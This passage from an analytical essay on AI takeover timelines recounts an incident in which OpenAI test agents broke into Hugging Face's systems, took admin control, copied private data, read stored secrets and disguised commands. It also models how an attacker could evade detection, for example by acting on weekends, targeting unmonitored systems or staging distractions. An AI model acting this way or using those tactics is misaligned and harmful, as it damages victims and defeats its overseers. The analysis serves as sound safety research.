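| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
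| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

(An earlier Reuters account, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai (2026), in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, put the first contact between the companies on or around 20 July. OpenAI's enquiry as a customer may explain the difference.)

### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

Just under 58 hours passed between the first leak and the last recovered action. It is less clear how much of that time passed before anyone at Hugging Face noticed. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which means Monday 13 July at the earliest. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to detection on Saturday 11 July.

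If Monday is right, detection took at least 43 hours and the response at most 14. If Saturday is right, detection took at most 19 hours and the response at least 38. The total is 58 hours either way, and it matters more than the split because the agents could keep working until both were over.

OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By 17:28 on 12 July, about 37 hours after the first leak and 21 hours before the end, they had also copied a large private dataset into OpenAI's environment. Hugging Face removed the agents, but too late to stop them from copying the data.

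Two-thirds of the 17,600 recovered actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, according to noze, but the alerts didn't get a high enough priority, and nobody connected them while it was going on. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests the weekend accounted for part of the delay.

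Hugging Face's response may not fully explain why the attack ended. METR found that a large fraction of the agents in two batches stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. If they had kept running, there would have been more activity to contain on the Monday, so 58 hours might be too low an estimate for a similar attack whose agents don't stop.

### Alerts that OpenAI did not recognise

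OpenAI took much longer than Hugging Face. By the time of the 19 July alert, its agents had been reaching the internet for eleven and a half days, and the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost six days. The alert came from separate actions, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

After the alert, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. In that time, the agents took control of more machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. They also solved one of the assigned challenges at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

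The response continued after the tests stopped. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported all work involving that family of models shut down by 23 July, stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July shut down another version that it had initially missed. The response time is therefore five and a half hours if it ends when people start to intervene, or ten days if it ends when they have found every copy.

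Detection time is similarly ambiguous. Detection in June took about a day if measured from the agents' takeover of the server to the first alert, on 27 June. The responders correctly traced that alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Around 26 May, another team at OpenAI had already seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet when it shouldn't have. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, 23 days after the June alert and about 55 days after the other team's observation.

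When the aim is to stop an AI, detection should count as finished only when someone who can act understands that they need to. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. No one has independently checked OpenAI's account of its detection and response, because METR's investigation did not cover them.

Missed and misjudged alerts are common in ordinary security work too. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes an analysis of 25 million alerts in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert labelled low-severity or informational. That comes to about one real threat a week for an average organisation, which receives around 450,000 alerts a year. Memory scans of the machines behind 82,000 alerts found 2,600 active infections, 51% of which security software had already marked as dealt with. These figures don't measure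 how long intruders stay, but an infection that a defender believes is gone can last a long time.

### Longer delays in other incidents

Several other AI incidents in 2026 took months to come out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during evaluations. This happened three times, according to ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so the delay was three to four months. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. Another case involved a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The access took place on 18 June and came to light in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

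Most of these delays are measured from the event to its disclosure, and a company can know about an incident for weeks before telling anyone. Only the Medicare case has a separate date for discovery, which took between 44 and 74 days. If the company that discovers the problem can also stop it, a delay in telling others hardly affects containment. But when the people who can stop it work somewhere else, as they did in July, the time taken to tell them adds to the response time.

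### The exposed interval

Let E be a plan's exposed interval, from its first detectable act until it is too late to stop it. If people need a time D to detect the plan and then a time R to respond, the plan outruns them when

E < D + R

This condition doesn't depend on how long the hidden preparation takes. Suppose an AI prepares unnoticed for 100 days and then needs ten more days in which people could notice it. If people take five days to detect it and three to respond, they stop it two days before it finishes. An AI that prepared in one day would begin the ten-day period 99 days earlier, but people would still stop it two days before it finished.

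Thinking speed matters much more after the first detectable act. If the AI spends four of the ten exposed days thinking, a speed factor of 10 cuts those four days to 0.4, and the AI finishes in 6.4 days, before the eight-day response is complete. If it spends all ten days waiting, faster thinking saves no time. To know whether faster thinking changes the outcome, an analyst therefore needs p for the exposed interval, which may be very different from p for the whole plan.

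Faster preparation can still help indirectly. An AI that is ready sooner may face weaker defences, as Slammer would have if its author had released it earlier. If the preparation isn't fully hidden, finishing it sooner also gives people less time to notice it.

"Detectable" has to mean detectable as a threat. The robot factories in *AI 2027* are visible for years, but most people in the story think the AI is building them to benefit humans. OpenAI's responders saw the message board on 27 June and thought it was safe to continue. In both cases the interval had started by any physical measure, but the people watching saw no reason to respond.

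Whether the condition holds also depends on the attacker's goal. E was about 37 hours for copying Hugging Face's private dataset and D + R was 58, so the agents succeeded with about 21 hours to spare. The same defenders were fast enough to stop the agents from keeping control of Hugging Face's systems.

### A small chance of discovery every day

D is rarely a fixed number of days, since discovery depends partly on luck. A simple alternative gives people the same chance h of discovering the plan on each day of the exposed interval. The chance that it stays hidden for n days is then

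(1 − h)^n

| Daily chance of discovery | Hidden after 3 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 91% |
| 2% | 94% | 55% | 16% |
| 10% | 73% | 4% | 0.01% |

If a plan has a 2% chance of being detected each day, shortening it from 90 days to 30 raises its chance of staying hidden from 16% to 55%. In this case, speed is useful even if it doesn't let the plan finish before any particular deadline.

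That result assumes that the risk of detection depends on how much time passes. If it depends on what the AI does, working faster gives no advantage. Doing three days' worth of suspicious acts in one day raises the daily chance of detection to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, and the chance of getting through 30 such days undetected is again 16%. In the Hugging Face attack, if each of the 17,600 actions had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the agents away, they would have had a 17% chance of escaping notice, whether they took four days or four months. Real risk is probably a mixture, since a person might walk past a screen at any time but an alarm goes off only when something triggers it.

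The calculation also assumes that every system is equally well monitored. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that nobody is monitoring the system, and that otherwise the daily chance of discovery is 4%. The average daily chance is still 2%, but the plan now has a 51% chance of staying hidden for 90 days instead of 16%. An AI that can find out which systems are unmonitored faces a lower risk than the average. This seriously weakens any argument that a slow plan is bound to be discovered.

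### Prepared defenders and patient attackers

People can plan their response before an incident happens. OpenAI's plan after this one includes thresholds for how to respond to misaligned behaviour during training, and clearer rules about who can order a pause. A rule that automatically suspended the affected test might have cut the five and a half hours on 19 July to minutes.

False alarms limit the use of automatic suspension. An organisation that receives 450,000 alerts a year, or about 50 an hour, can't stop work for each one. Automatic suspension is practical only for a small class of alerts, and the one on 27 June might not have qualified, since staff investigated it and decided it was no reason to stop.

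Defenders can use fast thinkers too. Hugging Face used AI to pick out the attack from its security data and then to analyse the logs in hours instead of the usual days. The analysis was unexpectedly delayed because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the logs, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and now advises other companies to have such a model ready beforehand. The automated safeguards on OpenAI's public products weren't running in these tests, but OpenAI claims they would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

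Requiring human approval can also stop an AI, even if the human responds slowly. An opinion piece from a security company, published by ITWeb, describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of more than 100 runs. In one run, it invented identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The code could not be accepted without the maintainer's consent, so the agent had to wait however long the maintainer took to decide.

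An attacker can also prepare for all of this by postponing its first detectable act until the later steps are ready, choosing a weekend, or starting several distractions at once. It might also interfere with the evidence. METR's investigators found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the records, because there were far too many for people to read.

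The agents in July had only until their test runs ended, so they couldn't be patient. That limit may be part of why they acted so openly, and it makes them a poor guide to how well a patient AI could hide.

### How quickly a government could act

Governments played little part in containing the attack. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, and sources told Satter and colleagues at Reuters that the FBI heard about it before OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about its agents. By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute was investigating how the models had behaved, according to Fakti's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says its a wake-up call*. US state attorneys later subpoenaed OpenAI. These steps were aimed at understanding or punishing what happened, so we can't infer much from their dates about how fast a government could move in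 an emergency.

Any government would have faced one of the delays in this chronology, because neither company knew until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that the agents were OpenAI's. An official with complete authority to shut down the responsible AI on 16 July would not have known which data centre to call. Hugging Face could protect itself without that information by cutting off its network, but nobody could stop the agents where they were running.

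OpenAI eventually found Hugging Face passwords and keys among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had independently found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. Either discovery alone might have been enough to connect the two investigations. Detection is therefore faster when many potential victims keep their own records, because only one of them has to recognise the attacker. A joint response is harder to speed up, because it may have to wait for the slowest organisation whose cooperation it needs.

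### A contained intrusion and a takeover

The agents had administrator-level control of important systems but were far from a takeover. Hugging Face could still disconnect its network, and OpenAI could still stop the tests and lock away the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The agents used outside machines to run commands, but OpenAI reports no copy of the models themselves running outside its control. In terms of the exposed interval, the agents never reached a point after which people couldn't stop them.

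To take over, an AI would have needed computers that its developer couldn't switch off, and some way of keeping them supplied and protected. Each of those steps takes time and may be detectable, so 58 hours is not an estimate of how long a takeover would take. The agents also showed no sign of wanting to take over. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, although the agents could have changed some of its source code.

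The incident is more worrying as evidence of how long humans take to respond. Two companies with unusual expertise in AI took between two and a half days and several weeks to notice and stop agents that were making little effort to hide. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. A takeover attempt would be exposed for longer if it had to build things or persuade people, but the AI behind it might also have read both companies' reports and be harder to detect.

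## What takeover arguments assume about the share that can be shortened

Most people who argue that AI could take over describe what the AI would do and suggest that it would happen quickly, but don't give a calendar like the one in AI 2027. Sceptics tend to list obstacles and conclude that a takeover would take years. Both conclusions depend on the accelerable fraction p, but hardly anyone on either side puts a number on it. We can still estimate the value each argument needs from the waits it includes and how long people would take to do the same thing.

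### Bostrom's four phases

*Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the book's four-phase takeover scenario. In the first phase, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. In the second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and grows far more intelligent than people. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to. In the fourth, overt implementation, it stops hiding and carries out the plan.

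Bostrom also considered how long AI might take to go from human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. These categories cover only the time to reach superintelligence, not the time a takeover would take. An AI could become superintelligent in a day and then spend five years on covert preparation.

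Covert preparation contains most of the wall-clock steps. The AI may have to persuade the people guarding it to let it out, earn money, and find somebody to act for it in the physical world. Bostrom used Yudkowsky's 2008 plan to illustrate how it might find that person. The covert phase ends when the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom gave no duration for it, so p can't be calculated for the whole takeover.

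Hiring people and buying equipment can leave evidence, so the period when the plan could be discovered may start during covert preparation, long before the AI means to reveal itself.

The takeoff speeds are easier to test. If people would need ten years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a takeoff of one year requires a p of at least 90%, and a takeoff of three days requires at least 99.92%. Bostrom instead used a formula in which the rate of improvement equals "optimization power" (the effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard improvement is). The formula has no separate term for waiting, so waiting has to be counted as recalcitrance. If half of the time in AI research is spent waiting and the researchers start to think ten times as fast, effort rises tenfold but progress is only 1.8 times as fast, so recalcitrance appears to rise 5.5-fold.

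The reading group's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument assumes that recalcitrance won't grow much once AI drives most of its own progress. Unless improvements also get easier to find, this comes close to assuming that p is nearly 1. *Superintelligence 6* reports that the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the assumption because he thinks faster thought wouldn't speed up progress very much before slower processes held it back.

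The same guide gives a good example of a feedback loop with a low p. If Google's employees spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, making search 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time. Even instant search would save only 0.5%, so improving search hardly helps Google make the next improvement.

### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) relies on the number of AI copies, not on fast thinking. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computer operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, to work for a year each. They could earn money to rent more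 computers and run more copies.

If each copy thinks at human speed, s is 1, and the inverted form of Amdahl's law gives no value for p because it divides by zero. The argument doesn't depend on a particular value of p, since the AIs' advantage is their numbers rather than their speed.

Karnofsky names more physical steps than Bostrom does. In his account, the AIs need property and servers that people can't shut down, which they might get through human allies, and then factories, robots and military equipment. He gives no durations for any of these steps and uses "quickly" for all of them, from renting a server to equipping an army.

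In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, people do much of the preparation themselves because it's profitable. They run huge numbers of AIs and perhaps let them operate robots and weapons, while the AIs mostly behave well and wait for a chance to win. If people ran only a few AIs, a rogue one would have to find its own servers, money and helpers, so more of the slow steps would come after it started its plan. Karnofsky expects some warning signs either way, but says that in revolutions people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. His claim about speed applies to the exposed interval, so it could be right even if the preparation took decades.

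### Cotra's year or two

In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would invent technologies radically faster than people could. She expects that "a year or two into this process" they would have developed things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

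The passage gives no human baseline, so p depends on the baseline the reader assumes. If thinking takes no time, p must be at least these values for the claim to hold.

| Human baseline | p for two years | p for one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |
| 30 years | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| 100 years | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| 300 years | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Cotra's claim about nanotechnology is much easier to believe than the one-week plan, because it allows a year or two for waiting instead of a week. Her claim about spacecraft is harder to believe, because people might well need centuries to build them. The year or two begins once the superhuman AIs exist, and she expects them to develop more powerful successors, so some of that time goes on AI research.

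Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very fast once they automated AI research, but it objects that almost nobody estimates how hard the resulting technologies would be to build. It proposes choosing a specific technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what physical tools they have, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. This is close to a critical-path analysis, and Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's work on energy production by robots.

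Epoch AI responds to doubts that such studies can work with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. It admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's case supports the idea that people can recognise a workable technology long before it exists. It also shows how much work can remain after somebody gets the basic physics right, but not how much of those 41 years a faster thinker could have saved.

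### Machinery that copies itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that slow infrastructure wouldn't hold an AI back for long. In MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), the AI first gets people to help it and then builds its own machinery. MIRI expects this dependence to be brief and says the process "can be extremely quick", because people are nowhere near the limits of how fast engineering can be. Algae, for example, are in effect solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day.

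Once such machinery works, its doubling time matters far more than the speed of thought. Twenty doublings multiply the starting quantity by about a million.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 20 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 seconds | A commenter's guess about ideal self-copying machines | 33 minutes |
| 1 day | Slightly slower than algae | 20 days |
| 3 weeks | Binder's solar power system, which doubles "on the scale of weeks" | 14 months |
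| 7.6 months | The robot economy in AI 2027 | 12.7 years |

A commenter made the 100-second guess under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a sceptical essay from 2018. Another reader objected that the machines would run short of a raw material, and the commenter accepted the point about supply. Algae are better evidence because they already exist, but they make only more algae, and only in suitable places. MIRI is right that nature permits fast physical growth, but as with the bacteria in the one-week plan, the comparison leaves out the time needed to develop a machine that grows that fast, which could be longer than all 20 doublings.

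### Control in days or weeks

Some people expect a fast takeover even without new machinery. They argue that a superintelligence could earn or steal enormous sums and get into most of the world's computers within days or weeks, and could then get people to do whatever it needed by hiring, persuading, tricking or threatening them.

If people would need five years to gain the same access, an AI could do it in two weeks only if p were at least 99.2%. That is conceivable for purely digital work, since the UK AI Security Institute's test of an unfamiliar program implied a p of at least 98.6%. Dealing with people is harder to speed up. A million people can read a message on the same day, but winning the trust of one important official may take months of meetings, however many copies of the AI are available.

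The estimate also covers only the time until the AI takes control. In the same version of the argument, the AI releases new pandemics, and if society collapses it keeps going with solar-powered chips and remotely operated robots. Its defenders accept that rebuilding a chip industry this way would take a long time, but think the AI would have as long as it needed. "Days or weeks" should therefore be compared with the four months before people lose their last chance in AI 2027, not the 34 months before the attack.

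### What the sceptics hold fixed

An argument that a takeover would take a long time also implies an upper limit on p, the share of the time that can be shortened. If people would need 30 years for a project and no thinker could finish it in less than ten, at least ten of the 30 years must be waiting, so p can't be above 67%.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that an AI couldn't gain a decisive advantage without new technology. Developing it would require experiments on real physical systems, most of which are too complex to simulate. The AI would also need power supplies, raw materials, factories, trained staff, and lawyers to obtain permits. The paper expects this infrastructure to take "many years or even decades", but doesn't say how long humans would need for the same work or which item would take longest.

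Permits are the weakest item on the list. The critic thinks an AI couldn't ignore the law until it had a lot of military power, but it might rent a building that already has its permits, buy a company, or break the law secretly. Experiments are a stronger objection because an AI can't avoid them in these ways, though it might need fewer than people do.

In reply to a reader, the critic conceded that all of these obstacles could be overcome and said only that an AI couldn't do it "in a matter of days". That is much easier to defend than the claim that it would take decades, and it is consistent with a takeover that takes eight months.

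Other sceptics cite large engineering projects. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. These examples show how long such projects take people, but treating 15 years as the minimum for an AI sets p to zero, which assumes that none of that time was spent thinking. If an AI could avoid two-thirds of it through faster design, fewer mistakes and quicker decisions, the same aircraft would take five years.

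A more specific objection is that chips and robots depend on long supply chains, and much of their power comes from a grid that people maintain. An AI that destroyed society before it could replace those people might lose electricity within weeks. Sceptics who raise this objection expect that any technology able to remove this dependence would need at least a year or so of real-world experiments.

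The usual answer is that the AI wouldn't have to copy today's industry. Companies designed their supply chains to be cheap, not simple, and an AI with no competitors could use slower machines that are easier to build and make up for their slowness by building more of them. Solar panels could also run some of its chips without a grid. At least one defender of the logistics argument accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

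Logistics is therefore a good reason to think that an AI would keep people alive and working for some time. It is weaker evidence about how soon the AI could be in charge of them, because a ruler can take control of an existing economy without building one first, as Stalin did.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these arguments with the earlier ones. Where nobody has stated a human baseline, the implied p is based on 30 years, an arbitrary figure that puts the claims on the same scale. All the values are calculated as if thinking took no time.

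| Case | Claimed duration | Human baseline | Implied p | Longest wall-clock step | Main source of speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's 2008 plan | About a week | Not stated | 99.94% | Not stated (the laboratory order takes 72 hours) | Changing the plan |
| AI 2027, to the attack | 34 months | Not stated | 91% | Robot production, about 2 years | Shortening and removing steps |
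| Sable | 3 years and a week | Not stated | 90% | Pandemic and robots, about 2½ years | Changing the plan, near the end |
| Amodei, on biology | 5–10 years | 50–100 years | 90% | Not stated | Shortening and removing steps |
| Bostrom's covert and overt phases | Not stated | Not stated | Can't be calculated | Not stated | Changing the plan |
| Karnofsky | Not stated | Not stated | Can't be calculated | Not stated | More workers, and steps that people finish beforehand |
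| Cotra, on nanotechnology | 1–2 years | Not stated | 93–97% | Not stated | More and better researchers |
| Control through money and computers | Days or weeks | Not stated | 99.9% for two weeks | Not stated | Removing steps |
| MIRI | "Extremely quick" | Not stated | Can't be calculated | Not stated | Changing the plan |
| The 2018 critique | Many years or decades | Not stated | At most 67% for ten years | Infrastructure | None (the plan stays the same) |
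| The logistics objection | At least a year or so | Not stated | At most 97% | Replacing human industry | Little (most supply chains stay the same) |

Only Amodei states a human baseline, which readers need to check whether a claimed time is reasonable, and he isn't describing a takeover. Most rows also lack the longest wall-clock step, although that step limits the plan's speed more than any other.

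Takeover estimates as short as a matter of days all depend on the AI replacing slow human infrastructure or doing without it, not just on doing the same things faster. Sceptics mostly assume that the AI would have to develop technology, build factories and supply itself in roughly the way people do now. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which plans are possible, which neither side can settle by arguing about how fast the AI thinks.

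The estimates also agree more than they appear to. The logistics objection is consistent with a takeover after a year or so of experiments, and Cotra expects nanotechnology after a year or two. The two positions differ on how likely this is and when to start counting, but their durations are compatible with each other, and neither is compatible with a week.

Better estimates of p are possible for some fields. If half of a field's resources go on experiments, a simple calculation gives a maximum speedup of 2, which is probably too low because a better thinker would skip unnecessary tests. A historian could instead count only the experiments that, in hindsight, the field needed to learn what it now knows. The resulting speedup would probably be too high, because real researchers also have to rule out ideas that turn out to be wrong.

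### A millionfold speedup

Arguments about fast takeovers often start from how fast a digital mind might run. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a mind a million times faster than a person's could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To a mind running ten thousand times faster than a person's, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, but catching it with an ordinary hand would still require moving that hand in about half a second.

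Amdahl's law shows when the difference between those two speeds matters.

| p | Speedup at s = 100 | At s = 10,000 | At s = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 909 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 5,000 | 9,901 | 10,000 |

If 99% of the time a plan would take people can be shortened (p = 0.99), an AI that thinks a million times as fast as people finishes only about 1% sooner than one that thinks ten thousand times as fast. Halving the waiting, from 1% of the time people would need to 0.5%, would double the speedup. So a disagreement about whether the AI could skip one slow experiment may affect the estimated finishing date far more than a hundredfold disagreement about its speed.

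There is a simple way to tell which kind of disagreement matters. Thinking and waiting take equal time when p/s = 1 − p, or

s = p / (1 − p)

If faster thinking can shorten a share p of a plan's time, the plan reaches half of its maximum speedup when the AI thinks p/(1 − p) times as fast as the original planner. That factor is 9 for p = 0.9, 99 for p = 0.99, and 999 for p = 0.999. An AI ten times as fast as that spends only an eleventh of the plan's time thinking, so further increases in speed can save at most about 9% of the time the plan still takes.

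A project that needs a thousand years of thinking at human speed and one year of waiting would take two years at a thousand times human speed, about 13 months at ten thousand times, and about a year and nine hours at a million times. Beyond a thousand times human speed, the argument is almost entirely about which steps make up the year of waiting, whether they have to happen one after another, and whether a different plan would need them.

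Speed still matters a great deal for AIs closer to today's. At 50 times human speed, an AI would finish a plan with p = 0.99 about 34 times as fast as people could. The maximum speedup for that plan is 100 times, and doubling the AI's speed would cut the time the plan takes by a third.

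## Uncertain step durations and late finishes

The values of p compared so far all come from fixed durations, as if a laboratory order always took three days and an official always took six months to win over. Real steps vary, and adding up one number per step usually gives too early a finish date. Part of the error arises because planners often estimate the most likely time for each step, while the average is longer because most jobs have more room to run late than to finish early. The rest comes from parallel steps that meet, because the next step has to wait for the last of them to finish.

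### PERT's three estimates

The US Navy faced this problem in the late 1950s with Polaris, a submarine-launched missile whose development might involve 5,000 separate events. Engineers on the programme said the only realistic way to forecast research was to give a range. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) introduced a method based on that advice, called PERT. Malcolm and colleagues (1959) presented it to other researchers in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*.

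An engineer gives three durations for each step: an optimistic one (a), the most likely one (m) and a pessimistic one (b). PERT converts them into an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

Suppose a delivery most likely takes three days, but could take as few as two or as many as ten. The average duration is then four days, with a standard deviation of 1.3 days. Ten such deliveries in a row would take 40 days on average, but a timeline built from the most likely durations would show 30.

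The pessimistic figure leaves out some serious delays. The Navy Special Projects Office asked for a time that about one in a hundred similar jobs would need, excluding "acts of God". These included shipwrecks, unusual strikes, and the failure of any research project that all the experts had expected to succeed. Engineers had to allow time for a failure and a fresh start only if the experts disagreed. Under that rule, a planner who was wrongly confident in a design would set aside no time to replace it.

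PERT then treats the path with the longest average duration as the critical one. Adding the average step durations along that path gives the expected finish, and adding the variances of the step durations gives the variance of the finish time. *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) quotes Malcolm and colleagues' admission that the expected times are "always too small". This is because PERT ignores the other paths, and one of them may turn out to be the longest.

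### Merge bias

Merge bias is the extra delay that PERT misses. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, worked out how long it is for two paths whose durations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and gave approximations for more. If the paths are independent, with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the later one finishes on average at

μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + dφ(α), with d = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/d

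Here φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α, and Φ(α) is the share of its area to the left of α. When the two paths have the same average μ and standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to μ + 0.56σ.

Slack reduces this delay. In *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, Van Slyke (1963) added a second path alongside one with an average duration of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. When the second path also averaged 10, the average time to finish both was 10.56. When it averaged 9.5, the time fell to 10.35, and when it averaged 8, to 10.05.

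Suppose a plan can't continue until four independent steps are finished, and each has an even chance of finishing by day 30. The chance that all four finish by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each step's duration is normally distributed with a mean of 30 days and a standard deviation of 5, the last step finishes on average at about day 35. A planner who wanted to be 95% sure that all four had finished would have to wait until day 41.

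If any one of the four is enough, the same uncertainty helps. The first finishes at about day 25 on average, and the chance that at least one is ready by day 30 is 94%. The Navy's report already noted that when engineers pursue alternatives in parallel and drop the rest once one works, the calculation should use the shortest time instead of the longest.

| Number in parallel | Average finish if all are needed | Average finish if one is enough |
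| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| 2 | Day 32.8 | Day 27.2 |
| 4 | Day 35.1 | Day 24.9 |
| 10 | Day 37.7 | Day 22.3 |

A planner can offset merge bias by running several independent attempts at each step at once and using whichever finishes first. With four attempts at each of the four required steps, the plan has an even chance of finishing by about day 28, compared with day 35 with one attempt per step. This takes 16 attempts instead of four, so it suits a planner with plenty of money and equipment.

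Large projects can have far more than four steps meeting at one point. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, describes a Coast Guard ship with 57 steps leading directly into its preliminary delivery. If each step had independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the delivery would still have had only a 56% chance of being on time.

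### How large the error is

According to Ballesteros-Pérez, the US Air Force commissioned a study of PERT because PERT's forecasts were repeatedly wrong in the same way. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (MacCrimmon and Ryavec, 1964) examines single steps and then whole networks. *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (Sullivan and Hayya, 1978) gives the largest errors found as 33% in the average and 17% in the standard deviation, and puts realistic errors below 5% or 10%. These percentages seem to describe the estimate for one step. For a whole network, MacCrimmon and Ryavec found that PERT's average finish is too early and its spread too wide unless one path is clearly longer than the rest.

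The error for a whole plan depends on how many paths are close to the longest, so no single percentage describes it. In one example network, Van Slyke found that PERT predicted 66 days and the true average was about 67. When he widened the spread of step durations, PERT predicted 72 days and the true average was 77.6, about 8% later. Sullivan and Hayya cite an example from Hartley and Wortham's *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* in which the bias was 172%. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which PERT made a manager's chances of finishing on time look very good when they were very poor.

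For most takeover timelines, merge bias is probably a modest correction compared with the disagreements over p, and it would not turn a week into 30 years. But faster thinking can change its size. In the earlier 85-day plan, the decision chain had 15 days of slack before it met the delivery chain. If each chain has a standard deviation of five days, merge bias at human speed is about an hour. At twice human speed the two chains are equally long, and if their waits still vary as much, merge bias adds nearly three days to a 50-day plan. At very high speeds the decision chain is 15 days longer than the delivery chain, and merge bias is almost zero again.

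### Which pattern the takeover stories follow

Most of the published scenarios combine both patterns.

| Scenario | Has to wait for all of these | Could use whichever succeeds first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's 2008 plan | Laboratory delivery and a human helper | Several designs and laboratories |
| *AI 2027*, to the attack | Enough robots, their suppliers, and the deal with the Chinese AI | Nothing stated |
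| Sable | Computers that keep running, and rivals that stay behind | Robots to replace people, or a breakthrough in understanding itself |
| The 2018 critique | Experiments, power, materials, factories, staff and permits | Nothing |

*AI 2027* is the most exposed to merge bias because its robot economy depends on many supply chains and its AI waits until everything is in place. The scenario gives a single date for the attack, mid-2030. If its step durations are averages, the average date of the attack would be somewhat later. The deal with the Chinese AI has slack, so the delay is more likely to come from the robot build-up.

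Sable can stop depending on people by either of two routes. Uncertainty about how long each route will take tends to make this happen sooner, because only one of them has to finish unexpectedly quickly. Uncertainty doesn't have this effect on requirements that both routes share, such as working computers.

The AI would have to overcome every obstacle on the sceptics' list. The defenders reply that any one route is only an example, which amounts to saying that the AI has many alternatives. But alternatives bring the finish forward only if the AI pursues them at the same time. If it tries one route for 30 days, finds that it fails and then starts another, those 30 days are added to the time the second route takes.

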